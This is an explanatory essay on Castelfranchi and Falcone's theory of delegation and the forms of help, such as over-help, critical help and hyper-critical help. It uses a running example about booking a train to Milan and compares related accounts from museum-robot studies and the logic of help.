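# Over-help and critical help: when a helper does more than, or something other than, what it was asked

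## Delegating a task and adopting it

Over-help and critical help are two ways of departing from a request while trying to serve the person who made it. A helper who over-helps does what was asked and adds something, while a critical helper achieves the result the person wanted in a way they did not ask for. The terms come from a theory of delegation that Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, researchers at Italy's National Research Council in Rome, developed between 1995 and 2001. They had in mind software agents, programs that act on someone's behalf with some independence, but they intended the theory to apply to people as well.

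Anna has a meeting in Milan. She asks her colleague Ben to book her on the 9:00 train there and the evening train back, so that she arrives by 12:30 and is home that night. If both trains have a free seat, Ben buys the tickets. But if track works will delay the 9:00 train's arrival until 13:00, he could buy the ticket anyway because she asked for it, call her, book an earlier train, or decide that she would do better to join the meeting by video and book nothing. Which of these options count as help, and which depart from her request, depends on what Anna delegated to him.

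### Origins of the theory

The Rome group came to study delegation through a broader interest in how social life arises from the goals and beliefs of individual agents. Conte and Castelfranchi published a monograph on that subject, *Cognitive and Social Action*, in 1995, and their earlier work had already dealt with goal adoption, or taking on someone else's goal. *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (Castelfranchi, 1997) discusses adoption alongside delegation and argues that the two are the basic ingredients of commitments and contracts and, through them, of exchange, cooperation and organisation.

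Castelfranchi also wrote a parallel series of papers with Falcone. The first, *"On behalf of .." Theory of delegation and levels of help* (1996), came out of the Italian artificial intelligence association's 1995 congress in Naples. They followed it with *Levels of help, levels of delegation and agent modeling* (1996) at a workshop in Portland, Oregon, and *Delegation Conflicts* (1997) at a European workshop on multi-agent systems in Ronneby, Sweden. Their long journal article, *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), gives three reasons for wanting such a theory. First, people commonly define an agent as something that performs tasks on behalf of somebody, and "on behalf of" needs an account of delegation. Second, an agent's autonomy comes in kinds and levels that depend on what somebody has delegated to it. Third, cooperation needs two attitudes, delegation on one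 side and adoption on the other.

Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* gives a compact set of definitions. It is a short conceptual paper for a 1999 Stanford symposium and reports no experiment, so the test of its definitions is whether they sort cases sensibly. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the two parties "client" and "contractor". Plainer terms are "principal" for the agent whose task it is (Anna) and "helper" for the agent who takes it on (Ben).

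### The task as an action and a result

Falcone and Castelfranchi call the object of delegation a task and define it as a pair, x = (α, g), in which α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action should produce. Whoever delegates an action also delegates some result of it, because people want actions done for their results. Someone who asks an assistant to fill in a booking form, for example, wants the booking. Delegating a result likewise includes delegating at least one action that leads to it, even if the principal could not say which.

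Anna named both the action, booking two particular trains, and the result, reaching Milan by 12:30 and getting home the same night. Strictly, a booking first produces tickets, and the arrival comes later in her plan. If she had said only "book me the 9:00 and the evening train", the tickets would have been the result she delegated, and arriving on time would have remained her own concern, though Ben might have guessed it. By adding "so that I'm there by 12:30", she made that part of her plan part of the task.

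When the trains run on time, performing the action also secures the result, so nobody notices that the two are separate. With the track works, Ben can either perform the action and miss the result, or secure the result without performing the action. Defining a task as a pair of action and result doesn't rank one above the other. Anna's request didn't either, because she had no reason to think about which mattered more when she spoke.

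In *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), Falcone and Castelfranchi still define a task as an action paired with a goal, and they explicitly allow the action to be undefined at the outset. They also tie an agent's power over a task to a context and a time. Ben has the power to book the 9:00 on Monday, when there are seats, but may no longer have it by Wednesday. An agent with this power is likely to succeed, but not certain to. Falcone and Castelfranchi give each agent a degree of ability between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that it will accomplish the task, and count the agent as having the power only when that number is above some high threshold.

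### Two attitudes in two minds

Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish delegating a task from adopting it, though everyday speech treats Anna's request and Ben's agreement as a single act of delegating. An agent delegates when it needs or likes another agent's action and includes that action in its own plan. An agent adopts a goal when it takes the goal on because another agent has it, and keeps it only as long as the other agent does. They write these as Delegates(A B x) and Adopts(B A x). Each is a set of beliefs, goals and intentions held by one agent, and the two agents need not have communicated.

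The clause about duration in the second definition matters when Anna's plans change. If the Milan office calls off the meeting and Anna drops the trip, Ben no longer has a reason to book it. If he kept looking for seats, he would be pursuing a project of his own that had started out as hers. The definition doesn't specify why he helps, which may be for wages, out of friendship or because he owes her a favour.

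With the two attitudes separated, it becomes possible to ask what each looks like without the other. The case of delegation alone is what Falcone and Castelfranchi call weak delegation, in which the principal simply exploits something that the helper is going to do anyway. Change the story a little. The organiser of the meeting has told Ben to buy tickets for everybody on a list. Anna sees her name there, mentions it to no one, and goes back to her work. She has delegated weakly if the following hold:

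- (a) The task is a goal of hers.
- (b) She believes that another agent, Ben, has the power to achieve it.
- (c) She believes that he will achieve it in time and, since Ben is the kind of agent that has intentions, that he intends to.
- (d) She prefers to achieve it through him.
- (e) It is her goal that the task come about through him.
- (f) For as long as (e) stands, she has the goal of not doing it herself.

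The first four conditions make up what the paper describes as the potential for relying on Ben, or Anna's trust in him. The last two are the decision to rely. The split matters because, as Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) point out in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, trust comes in degrees and the decision does not. Anna may be fairly sure or very sure of Ben, but she either leaves the booking to him or does not. If she does, she takes a risk because, under (f), she has stopped looking for a ticket herself and will have none if he forgets.

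Under condition (d), Anna prefers that Ben do the task, which in this theory means she believes she depends on him. The dependence can be slight. Anna could probably book the train herself in five minutes but would rather work on her slides. The dependence is stronger when the principal lacks the knowledge, skill or speed of reaction the task requires, and Falcone and Castelfranchi expected software agents to be useful mostly in such cases. The 2022 paper adds that people act on the dependence they believe in, which may be an illusion. Anna might rely on Ben to book the train even though he has lost his company card and hers is in her bag.

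Weak delegation exists only in the principal's mind, so the other party does not have to know about it or even have a mind. Anna can weakly delegate to a ticketing system that renews her seat every week. The part of (c) about intentions then no longer applies, and the rest is unchanged.

Adoption can also happen without delegation. Ben notices the Milan meeting in Anna's calendar, remembers that she tends to leave trains to the last minute, and reserves her a seat. He has taken on a goal because it is hers. Her plan does not include any action of his, and on Falcone and Castelfranchi's account she needs only a need, not a plan. The list above explains a familiar way for such unrequested help to go wrong. Anna does not have the goal in (f), so nothing keeps her from booking a seat as well, and she may end up with two tickets and a cancellation fee. The one-sided case of the ticket list has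 the opposite weakness. If the organiser tells Ben to drop the list, he breaks no promise to Anna, because he never made her one.

### When the two meet

In the original story, Anna asks and Ben agrees. Falcone and Castelfranchi call her side of this strict delegation and his side strict adoption, and they hold that neither can exist without the other. The two together make a contract, their term for any agreement of this kind, signed or not.

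The conditions come in two stages. Before the agreement, Anna has the task as a goal, believes that Ben has the power to achieve it and prefers to achieve it through him. Ben also believes that he has that power. After the agreement, these facts and several new ones become mutual beliefs, meaning that Anna and Ben both believe them, each believes that the other does, and so on. The new facts about Anna are that she believes Ben will do the task in time and has made it her goal to get it done through him and not do it herself. The new facts about Ben are that he believes the task is a goal of hers, intends to achieve it for her and is socially committed to her to do so.

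In weak delegation, Anna must believe that Ben will book the train before she can decide to rely on him. In the agreed form, she comes to believe this only after the agreement, which suggests that she expects the ticket largely because he said he would get it. Their mutual beliefs also repair both one-sided failures, because Ben knows that she has stopped looking for a ticket herself, and she knows that he knows.

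Delegation can fall between exploiting someone and reaching an agreement with them. Slides by Troquard, Castelfranchi and colleagues (2006), for a talk on *Delegation and mental states*, attribute weak, mild and strict forms of delegation to the 1998 theory. The 1999 paper omits the mild form, but its definitions leave room for it. Weak delegation excludes agreement, request and even influence, and strict delegation requires agreement, so mild delegation is presumably influence without agreement. For example, Anna leaves the agenda on Ben's desk with the train times circled in red and waits for him to act. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, include the strength of a delegation among the factors that affect the helper's autonomy.

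*Delegation and mental states*, a later formal treatment by Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007), including Castelfranchi, covers some of this middle ground by making a different distinction. In passive delegation the principal awaits the other's act, while in active delegation the principal does something to induce it. The slides give the examples of Gabriela expecting her flatmate to clean the bathroom and Gabriela forcing her flatmate to clean it. Under the paper's logic, people can intend a state of affairs only if they want it, do not believe that it already holds, and believe that it will not come about without their own intervention, so nobody can intend that the sun should rise. It follows that a principal who delegates passively intends neither the result nor that the helper bring it about, because, for all the principal knows, the helper will act regardless. A principal who delegates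 actively does intend that the helper bring it about.

The formal version is looser than the 1999 list. It counts as passive delegation any case where the principal, among other conditions, thinks it possible that the helper will act unprompted, whereas condition (c) requires her to believe that he will. If Gabriela sits on the sofa wanting a clean bathroom and thinks only that the helper might clean it unprompted, she is delegating under the formal version but merely wishing under the 1999 list. The older condition seems closer to what people mean by relying on someone.

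Longin and Nguyen (2009), in *Delegation as a communicative act*, argue that people delegate by communicating, just as they promise or order, and that Falcone and Castelfranchi leave this side of delegation implicit. For Longin and Nguyen, what the Rome theory calls weak delegation is only reliance, one component of delegation. The principal must also intend to let the helper know about the reliance, and must have the authority to change what the helper may do. In delegation by request, the helper gains a new permission. A mechanic, for example, may not touch a car until its owner asks for the repair. In delegation by order, the helper gains an obligation, as when a company president sends an employee to a press meeting.

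The criticism has some force when a helper goes beyond a request. If a request gives permission, it does so only for the action requested. Ben may charge two train tickets to Anna's card, but her request does not by itself allow him to charge a hotel room to it. Falcone and Castelfranchi cover such cases with a separate notion, entitlement, which is shared knowledge that the principal will not oppose a given initiative. But Longin and Nguyen's condition that the action was forbidden beforehand is too strong for ordinary life. Ben was always free to buy Anna a ticket with his own money, yet she still delegates the booking to him when she asks him to do it. The broad usage is also deliberate. In *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, Castelfranchi contrasts his notion with the institutional one, in which the delegating party also empowers the other and passes on resources and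 responsibility, and calls his own more basic.

### How much the request leaves open

Falcone and Castelfranchi place every delegated task on a scale by how fully the principal has specified it. In closed delegation, at one end, the principal spells out each elementary action and expects the helper to execute it, as in "Go to this page, choose the 9:00, coach 4, seat 21, pay with this card." In open delegation, at the other end, the principal gives a complex or abstract action, or only a result, and leaves the means to the helper, as in "Get me to Milan by 12:30 and home that night."

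A helper who is given only a result to achieve has to find a plan, sometimes choose between several, and then carry one out. Falcone and Castelfranchi call these meta-actions, meaning actions whose object is another action. They say that a helper has discretion over a task when some decision about it belongs to the helper. Open delegation always gives the helper some discretion, whether or not the principal thought of that.

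A request can also leave open whether and when to act. When it states a condition, as in "If the rail union calls a strike, hire me a car", Ben only has to check whether the condition is met, though checking can take planning of its own. "Hire me a car if need be" states no condition, so Ben has to work out what would count as need.

Closed delegation is quick, and the principal knows what result to expect. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper about handing tasks to AI systems, includes in its list of task features how much freedom a task grants, how finely it is specified and how often someone monitors it, which is close to the vocabulary of the 1990s. It also borrows from management research the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that someone who has accepted an authority will carry out without critical thought. If train bookings fall inside Ben's zone, he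 will book the 9:00 promptly, even on the day of the track works.

A principal can never fully specify a task delegated to an autonomous agent, because the agent must at least monitor its own actions and adjust them as it goes. Some principals leave more open than this because they prefer to, and others because they lack the skill to say how the task should be done. Falcone and Castelfranchi put most weight on a further reason, which is ignorance of the world and how it changes. Suppose Anna speaks to Ben in a corridor on Monday morning. When Ben opens the booking site that afternoon, he sees which trains are full, what engineering work is being done on the line, and that the last evening train does not run on Thursdays. Anna could not have seen any of this when she spoke to him. The plan depends partly on knowledge that is available only where and when someone carries it out. Falcone and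 Castelfranchi (2000), in *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, state that if a principal wants the benefit of local knowledge and local adaptation, the delegation cannot be fully specified.

Anna could list the contingencies in her request, as in "the 9:00, or if that is full the 8:10, or if there is a strike the coach". Each clause closes the task a little, takes her time, and covers one more of the things that might happen, so after three or four she might as well book the train herself. Economists have built a theory of contracts on the same observation. As *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support in organisations, summarises it, nobody can specify all contingencies in advance, so the outcome depends on how people adapt afterwards and on who has the right to decide whatever the contract did not cover.

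Economists worry about this for a different reason. They start from helpers with interests of their own, and the same paper cites the result that delegation is efficient only when the two parties' preferences are close enough. Falcone and Castelfranchi set the helper's private goals aside. Their Ben wants nothing out of the trip for himself, but the openness still has a drawback. The more capable a helper is of solving problems and choosing between options, the less it simply obeys, and the more likely it is to come back with something other than what the principal expected.

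### Who checks, and who starts

Openness concerns the means and the occasion. Two further things can pass to the helper or stay with the principal.

One is control, which in this theory means only verifying that an action succeeded or that its result holds. When Anna hands over the booking, somebody may still have to make sure that the tickets exist and carry the right date. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities: the helper checks, a third agent checks, the principal checks herself, or she gives up the check and nobody does it. People rarely settle this aloud. It may follow from their roles or from how earlier errands went. It matters when the helper departs from the request, because the principal would find out through the check. If Anna reads the confirmation that evening and sees 8:10 where she expected 9:00, she has time to object. If no one reads it, she learns of the change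 when she reaches the platform at 8:50.

The other is initiative, which Falcone and Castelfranchi divide into two kinds. A helper acts *motu proprio*, of its own motion, when it chooses the time to carry out a task it already has. Ben knows that cheaper fares go on sale on Tuesday, so he waits until then. His task left the timing open, and it does no harm if the principal doesn't know it. Spontaneous or pro-active help goes further, because the helper enlarges the task or starts a new one. It acts without a request or beyond one, perhaps before the principal has formed any wish.

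In the 2001 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi add the freedom to reopen the negotiation, which they call meta-autonomy. Ben has it if he may come back and say that the 9:00 is a bad idea. It is separate from his freedom over the means. An assistant who has strict instructions but may question them at any time is in a quite different position from one who has the same instructions and cannot question them.

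When a principal delegates only part of a plan and leaves open how to do it, the helper need not know the rest of the plan, and the principal need not know how the helper carries out the part. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe the result as a truly distributed plan, in which at least one agent knows each part but no agent knows the whole. Ben knows the trains, while Anna knows that a client will be waiting for her at Milan station when the 9:00 comes in. If she has not told him, a sensible change he makes can undo an arrangement he has never heard of.

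### What counts as beyond the request

Whether a helper has departed from a task therefore depends on how much the request fixed. Suppose Ben reads about the track works and books the 8:10. If Anna's request was "book me the 9:00", he has done something other than what she asked. If it was "get me to Milan by 12:30", he has done only what she asked, because choosing the train was part of the task. His action and his reason for it are the same in both cases. Similarly, booking a hotel room for the night before goes beyond "book my trains" but would probably be an ordinary part of "organise my trip". So a principal who complains that a helper went too far is always also making a claim about how much the request had fixed.

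The principal and the helper can disagree in good faith about whether a delegation is closed or open. Falcone and Castelfranchi define the two types both by what the principal believes she is delegating and by what the helper believes he is adopting, and they warn that different readings of the same specification can lead to misunderstanding and conflict. Anna may think she gave Ben an instruction (closed delegation), while Ben thinks she gave him an aim (open delegation). He may then do something he considers part of the task but she does not.

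Her actual request, like most, is specific about some things and leaves others open. She specified the outward train to the minute. "The evening train" may refer to one train or three, and if there are three, Ben has to choose, and any of them would be within what she asked. She said nothing about the fare, the class or the seat. She also stated the result she wanted, which the 8:10 serves better than the train she named. Ben therefore departed from the action she specified but carried out her request as judged by the result she gave as her reason.

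## The forms of help, from part of the task to a different task

When Ben books the 8:10 because the 9:00 would reach Milan too late, he gives Anna what Falcone and Castelfranchi call critical help. The Rome group has named seven forms of help. Six of them differ in whether the helper carried out the requested action or changed it, and in whether the principal got part of the requested result, all of it, or all of it and more. In the remaining form, hyper-critical help, the helper drops the request to achieve something else that is good for the principal.

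The table below applies the seven forms to Anna's trip. For literal help, sub-help and over-help, both trains run on time. For the three forms of critical help, the railway has cancelled the 9:00, but a coach will still get her to Milan by 12:30. For hyper-critical help, the trains run but Anna has a fever.

| Form | Requested action | Requested result | Anna's wider plan | What Ben does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
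| Literal help | As requested | All of it | Stays the same | Books both trains |
| Sub-help | Only part | Only part | Has a gap | Books only the outward train |
| Over-help | As requested | All of it, plus something | Stays the same, but Ben does more of it | Books both trains and a taxi to the meeting |
| Critical help | Changed | All of it | Changes only in the part Ben took on | Books the coach, and the evening train back |
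| Critical sub-help | Changed | Only part | Changes in Ben's part and has a gap | Books the coach and no return |
| Critical over-help | Changed | All of it, plus something | Changes in Ben's part, and he does more of the rest | Books the coach, the evening train back and a taxi |
| Hyper-critical help | Not performed | Not achieved, or not fully | Gives way to something Anna had not considered | Books nothing and moves the meeting online |

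Literal help means adopting exactly the task that the principal delegated. A task pairs an action with a result, so literal help is possible only while the action still leads to the result, which it doesn't on the day of the track works. Suppose Ben knows about the works but buys the 9:00 ticket anyway, because Anna said 9:00. He has performed the whole action, but she will get only half the result. She will be home that night, but she won't be in Milan by 12:30. Cantucci and Falcone (2022), in *Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant*, define sub-help as satisfying only a part of the state of the world that the principal delegated. By that definition Ben has given sub-help, which seems a fair description even though he followed Anna's instruction exactly.

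Falcone and Castelfranchi list several situations in which a helper might depart from the request. The helper may be unable to do what the principal expects. The expected action may be useless or self-defeating, it may endanger the principal's other goals, or there may be a better way. A cancelled train makes Anna's request impossible, a late one makes it self-defeating, and a fever makes it bad for her. A faster coach would leave her request workable but second best. The label applies whatever the reason, so booking the coach is critical help whether Ben had no alternative or just prefers coaches, though Anna would probably react very differently to the two cases. Falcone and Castelfranchi also use the term whether the helper proposes the different plan or carries it out directly.

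### Three versions of the list

The list has changed since the 1999 paper, which defines five forms: literal help, over-help, critical help, critical over-help and hyper-critical help. That paper mentions sub-help once, without defining it. In their 2000 paper on conflicts between client and contractor, Falcone and Castelfranchi count sub-help among the mismatches between what a principal delegates and what a helper provides. Cantucci and Falcone's 2022 list includes sub-help and critical sub-help but omits hyper-critical help, leaving the six combinations of answers to the two questions above. *Redefining User Expectations* (2023), a paper from the same institute about a museum robot, lists all seven forms.

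The papers also differ on how sub-help comes about. In *Redefining User Expectations*, it occurs when the robot attempts literal help and fails, but still reaches some sub-goal of the task. Cantucci, Marini and Falcone describe it the same way in *Effects of Robot’s Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario*. On this reading, nobody chooses to give sub-help. Ben gives it if the evening train has sold out and he can only get the outward ticket. The 2000 paper traces its mismatches to the helper's initiative or to poor delegation, which suggests that sub-help can also be deliberate. For example, Ben might leave out the return ticket on purpose because he thinks Anna can easily buy it herself in Milan.

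The trouble comes from an ambiguity in the 1999 definitions, which describe literal help by what the helper adopts and critical help by what the helper achieves. Helpers usually achieve what they adopt. But if Ben's coach breaks down on the motorway, Ben has adopted a plan for getting Anna to Milan on time and achieved nothing. It seems more sensible to classify help by what the helper sets out to do and to record failures separately, because otherwise a breakdown could change what kind of help Ben gave.

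In the 1999 version, a helper who over-helps goes beyond the delegated task without changing the principal's plan. The 2022 version adds that the helper includes that plan in a "hierarchically superior plan". The taxi fits this version well because Anna's train journey is part of a larger plan to attend a meeting, which also includes getting from the station to the office. The addition gives over-help a limit that the older definition lacks. If Ben has a box of chocolates delivered to her seat, he has done more than she asked, but the chocolates are a present and have no place in any plan that contains the train journey.

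It is less clear whether the superior plan belongs to the helper or the person being helped. Cantucci and Falcone say that in critical over-help the original plan becomes part of a "new meta-plan", and the word "new" suggests that the helper may have drawn it up. Ben has to infer Anna's larger plan, and he can get it wrong. If the client is meeting her at the station and driving her to the office, the taxi duplicates a step she has already arranged. If she takes it to avoid wasting the booking, her plan has changed after all.

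The definitions of hyper-critical help differ too. The 2023 version adds that the principal need only have overlooked the goal or interest in that particular interaction with the helper. The versions also describe the results differently. The 1999 definition requires that the helper neither perform the delegated action nor "totally" achieve the delegated results, while the 2023 definition drops "totally" and requires that the helper not satisfy the results. Anna wanted to be in Milan by 12:30 and home the same night. When Ben moves the meeting online, she is home that night because she never left. The 1999 wording allows for this partial success, but the later wording, read strictly, does not. The older wording is better, but booking the coach with no return also fits it, since Ben neither performs the delegated action nor achieves the whole result. Only his reason can then separate critical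 sub-help from hyper-critical help. He gave critical sub-help if he left out the return because every seat had gone, but hyper-critical help if he thought that Anna, who looked exhausted, should spend the night in Milan, an interest she had not considered.

The 2022 list omits hyper-critical help, but the idea remains. Cantucci and Falcone describe critical help as a substantial change to the user's request that accounts for needs the user could not assess. Serving such needs is very close to what the other two papers call hyper-critical help.

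### Which result counts

The museum robot is similarly hard to classify. A visitor names an artistic period, and the robot offers a tour that includes important works from other periods. The Rome group calls this critical help. That label is right if the visitor wanted a good tour, but if she wanted a tour of that period, she didn't fully get what she wanted, and the robot's choice looks more like hyper-critical help.

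The uncertainty arises because a result is usually a means to some further result. Ben books Anna a ticket so that she can take a train that reaches Milan by 12:30. She wants to be there for the meeting, which she hopes will lead the client to sign a contract. Suppose she is healthy and Ben moves the meeting online only because of the track works. If the result is her arrival in Milan, he has not delivered it. If it is her taking part in the meeting, he has delivered it by other means and given critical help. If it is a signed contract, whether he has delivered it depends on whether this client will sign one after an online meeting.

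A helper who departs from a request leaves this chain near the bottom and rejoins it higher up. The coach rejoins it at Anna's arrival in Milan, and the video call at the meeting. Help is critical if it rejoins the chain at or below the result the principal delegated, because she then gets that result. If it rejoins the chain above that result, the helper has served her larger purpose without doing or delivering what she asked. Whether help counts as critical therefore depends on where one places the delegated result. If that result is "Anna holds a ticket for the 9:00", even the coach is not critical help, but if it is "Anna's work goes well", almost any departure that turns out well is critical help.

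The video call for a healthy Anna also exposes a gap in the list. It isn't critical help if the delegated result was being in Milan by 12:30. But it isn't hyper-critical help either, because that form requires a goal or interest the principal had not taken into account, and Anna had taken the meeting into account. The online meeting in the table is hyper-critical because she has a fever. Cantucci and colleagues mention two situations that help to explain the difference: a delegated task may be part of a more complex goal, or it may conflict with other goals that the person has not consciously considered. Ben serves the larger goal of Anna's plan when he moves the meeting online to avoid a delay, but if he does it because she is ill, he is protecting her health, which her plan left out.

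*Redefining User Expectations* gives the example of a museum visitor who asks a robot to plan a visit to the room with a famous Picasso. Because that room is crowded and she loves the Italian Renaissance, the robot recommends the Michelangelo room instead, which still serves her purpose of enjoying some art. The robot also takes on a different task, looking after her health. It suggests a stop at the museum bar if her blood sugar drops, and it may call an ambulance if her heart rate becomes abnormal.

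The theory offers a few ways to determine the level of the result, and the simplest is to go by the request. Anna said "so that I'm there by 12:30", which makes her arrival the result. But many requests name only an action, and the rule that delegating an action includes delegating "some result" of it doesn't specify which one. For example, a ticket, an arrival and a signed contract are all results of booking a train.

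Another way is to look at the word "relevant". Falcone and Castelfranchi define critical help as achieving the relevant results of the requested action, but they do not say what makes a result relevant. It makes more sense here to count the results that the next steps of the principal's plan need. When they discuss checking a task, they also include the execution of the action itself, but under that definition a helper who replaces the action would always miss a relevant result. If a client is waiting for Anna on the platform, her plan requires her to arrive at the station. A coach that drops her at a depot across town at 12:30 meets the deadline she stated but not that requirement. On this reading, the level depends on her plan, whatever words she used. The drawback is that Ben may not know the plan.

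A third approach, probably the best, starts from the helper's part in the principal's plan. Ben's part is getting Anna to Milan and back, and hers is walking into the office and holding the meeting. If he books a coach, he changes steps in his own part and hers can go ahead as before, but if he moves the meeting online, he changes steps she had kept for herself. The delegated result then lies at the point where his part ends and hers begins. If they have made an agreement, both should know roughly where that point is.

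This gives a clear answer for Anna's original request but not for every request. If she had said "Sort out Milan for me", she and Ben might never have settled where his part ended, and the theory offers no other way to settle it. In such a case, naming the result along with the label is more informative. Ben's video call was critical help with attending the meeting but no help with getting to Milan.

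### What the classification assumes about the helper

Falcone and Castelfranchi set aside misunderstanding as well as the helper's private goals, so their helper always reads the request and the principal's plan correctly. Both assumptions make sense, because if a helper who understands everything and wants nothing for itself can still come into conflict with the principal, the conflict must come from delegation and help themselves. But the classification has trouble with real helpers, who misunderstand things and have goals of their own.

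Suppose Anna asks Ben to book the 9:00 train, but he hears "the 8:00" and books that. She arrives in good time on a train she did not ask for. To her this looks like critical help, while Ben believes he has given literal help. Each of the seven forms compares one delegated task with one adopted task, so they cannot describe a case where Anna and Ben understand the delegated task differently. The mistake may still matter a great deal the next time she asks him for something.

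The assumption becomes more demanding as the helper moves further from the request. To give literal help, Ben mostly has to understand what Anna said. To give critical help, he also has to know the purpose of her request. Over-help requires him to know the rest of her plan, and hyper-critical help requires him to know what is good for her. He can be wrong about any of these. *Redefining User Expectations* acknowledges that a robot that goes beyond the user's stated goals may misinterpret those goals, and that the user may not want a robot to act as a tutor unasked.

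A different difficulty arises when the helper has goals of his own. Suppose Ben chooses the coach because he collects loyalty points with the coach company. The coach still arrives by 12:30, so Anna gets her result. But in the Rome theory, adopting a goal means having it because the other person has it. Since Ben also wanted the points, it is unclear whether he acted because of Anna's goal.

Salice and Satne (2020), in *Helping Others in Interaction*, define helping more broadly, as contributing to another person's goal while predicting that this will benefit that person. They treat selfish and altruistic motives separately. In their example, two philosophers, Alba and Simon, are writing a paper together, and Simon gets stuck on his part. Alba steps in because she wants the paper finished. She knows that this also helps Simon, but she need not intend to help him. Salice and Satne call this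 indirect help. Help is direct when the helper intends to contribute to the other person's goal.

Suppose Simon had asked Alba only to check his spelling, and she also repaired a faulty argument. To him this looks like over-help. But if she did it for the sake of her own paper, she did not adopt his goal in the Rome sense, and strictly speaking none of the seven forms applies. People who share a project help each other like this all the time, so the classification leaves out much ordinary help.

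The assumption that the helper has no goals of its own matters most for hyper-critical help. With the other six forms, Anna can compare what she got with what she asked for. If Ben books nothing and says he was thinking of her health, she has no requested result to check and has to take his word for why he did it, though a helper who disliked booking trains could give the same reason.

### Help as weak control

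In *On Help and Interpersonal Control*, Bottazzi and Troquard treat help very differently, as a weak form of control that one agent has over the outcome of another agent's attempt. They do not require the helper to adopt anyone's goal or even to have an intention, nor do they require the other person to accept the help.

Bottazzi and Troquard take their model case from the logician Dag Elgesem, whose one-year-old son was learning to eat with a spoon. Sometimes the boy got the food into his mouth, and when he missed, his father put it there. They hold that the father was helping during the whole meal, even when the boy managed by himself, because he was ready to step in.

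To make this precise, they use a logic with two basic operators. E_a φ means that agent a brings about the state of affairs φ, and A_b φ means that agent b tries to bring about φ. Anything an agent brings about is true. Trying carries no such guarantee. Nobody can bring about a tautology, which is a statement that is true whatever happens. With a as the helper and b as the person helped, successful help is:

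E_a(A_b φ → φ) ∧ A_b φ

In words, a makes sure that φ holds if b tries for it, and b does try. Whatever a brings about is true, so it is true that φ holds if b tries for it. Since b does try, φ holds.

The control is weak because it only concerns what happens if the other person tries. Strong control would be E_a E_b φ, in which a brings it about that b brings about φ, but Elgesem did not make his son eat. Bottazzi and Troquard compare weak control with what the philosopher John Martin Fischer calls guidance control. Fischer imagines a car with a fault that makes it turn right whichever way the driver steers. A driver who steers right is still guiding the car, even though it could not have gone left.

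Weak control can also work against someone. When one driver tries to change lanes, another can make sure the attempt fails by speeding up to close the gap. The formula has the same structure, but the outcome is the opposite of what the first driver was trying for, so it isn't help. Bottazzi and Troquard also prove that one kind of apparent help, which they call faked assistance, is impossible. Suppose Ben promises to ensure that Anna has a ticket, provided that she buys it herself. If she buys a ticket then she has one, whatever Ben does, and nobody can bring about something that is true anyway.

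The formula has no place for the requested action, so it cannot distinguish literal help from critical help when both lead to the same result. But anyone using it must specify the result φ, which is useful for the problem of levels. Suppose that asking Ben is Anna's way of trying to get to Milan. When Ben books the coach, he helps her to be in Milan by 12:30, but he does not help her to hold a ticket for the 9:00.

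The logic also does not allow the inference from "someone is trying for φ" to "they are trying for φ or ψ". Bottazzi and Troquard reject the parallel inference for bringing things about. In their example, someone who posts a letter does not thereby bring it about that the letter is posted or burnt. Likewise, if Anna is trying to attend in person, Ben cannot deduce that she is trying to attend either in person or by video. She might be happy with either, but he has to learn that from what he knows of her.

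Requiring an attempt gives a different way of separating critical from hyper-critical help. When Ben moves the healthy Anna's meeting online, he helps her attend it, because she is trying to attend. This gives a clear description of the case that fell between the Rome definitions. The Anna with a fever is trying to travel, not to rest, so Ben does not help her to rest in this sense, however much good it does her. Bottazzi and Troquard say that an assistance is justified only if the condition it responds to includes an attempt by the other person, and they associate the lack of such a condition with paternalism. They do, however, count it as help when a helper overrides a badly chosen request to serve the goal behind it, even without acceptance. In the Rome vocabulary, this would be critical help.

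Their account also covers the misreadings that Falcone and Castelfranchi set aside. They describe a Norwegian chocolate advertisement in which a jogger stops at his sports car, parked near a cliff, and leans on it to stretch. A passing driver thinks the jogger is trying to push the car over the edge, stops, and pushes it over for him. Bottazzi and Troquard add an operator for belief and replace the jogger's attempt with the driver's belief in an attempt. The driver makes sure that the car goes over if he believes the jogger wants it to, and he does believe this. They see an aspect of helping in this and call such cases subjective help. The case in which Ben heard "the 8:00" is another example.

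Because the definition is so broad, an act can count as help even if it wasn't done for anyone's sake. In one of Bottazzi and Troquard's examples, a football defender accidentally deflects a shot into his own net. By their definition, he has successfully helped the attacker to score. His deflection and Ben's coach booking can have the same logical form, and telling them apart requires returning to the Rome idea of adopting a goal because someone else has it.

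## Acting for interests the principal did not state

When Anna has a fever and Ben books nothing, he is looking after her health, which her request did not mention. The Rome theory separates goals from interests. A goal is a state of affairs that an agent wants and that guides what the agent does, such as Anna's being in Milan by 12:30. An interest is something that is good for the agent, whether or not the agent wants it or knows of it. Rest would be in Anna's interest even if she did not yet know she had a fever. Conte and Castelfranchi counted interests, like relations of dependence, among the facts about agents that can hold without being in anyone's mind.

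An interest can be missing from someone's goals for different reasons. Anna may not know that she is ill. She may know it but not have thought about what a day of travelling will do to her. Or she may have thought about it and decided that this client is worth a week in bed. In the first two cases a warning from Ben would probably change what she wants, but in the third it would not.

*Redefining User Expectations* uses the single heading "broader interests or active goals" for both what a person has already planned and what someone with her profile could be interested in. A helper needs different evidence for each. Ben can look up Anna's plans in her calendar, but he has to guess what she could be interested in. Neither category clearly includes something good for her that she would turn down if he offered it.

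### What the helper claims to know

A helper who acts on a goal claims only to know a good way of reaching it, but one who acts on an interest claims more. Ben has to believe that rest would be good for her, that it matters more than the meeting, and that she has failed to see this. He may well be right that rest would be good for her, since that is a medical question. He is less able to judge whether it matters more than the meeting, because he doesn't know what the contract means to her.

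Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that a real collaborator, as opposed to a tool, should take care of the principal's interests, mainly because she may not know enough to ask for the right thing. This is a good reason for Ben to correct Anna about the trains, or even about her temperature, but it gives him no special authority on how much the meeting should matter to her.

### From the Picasso to the ambulance

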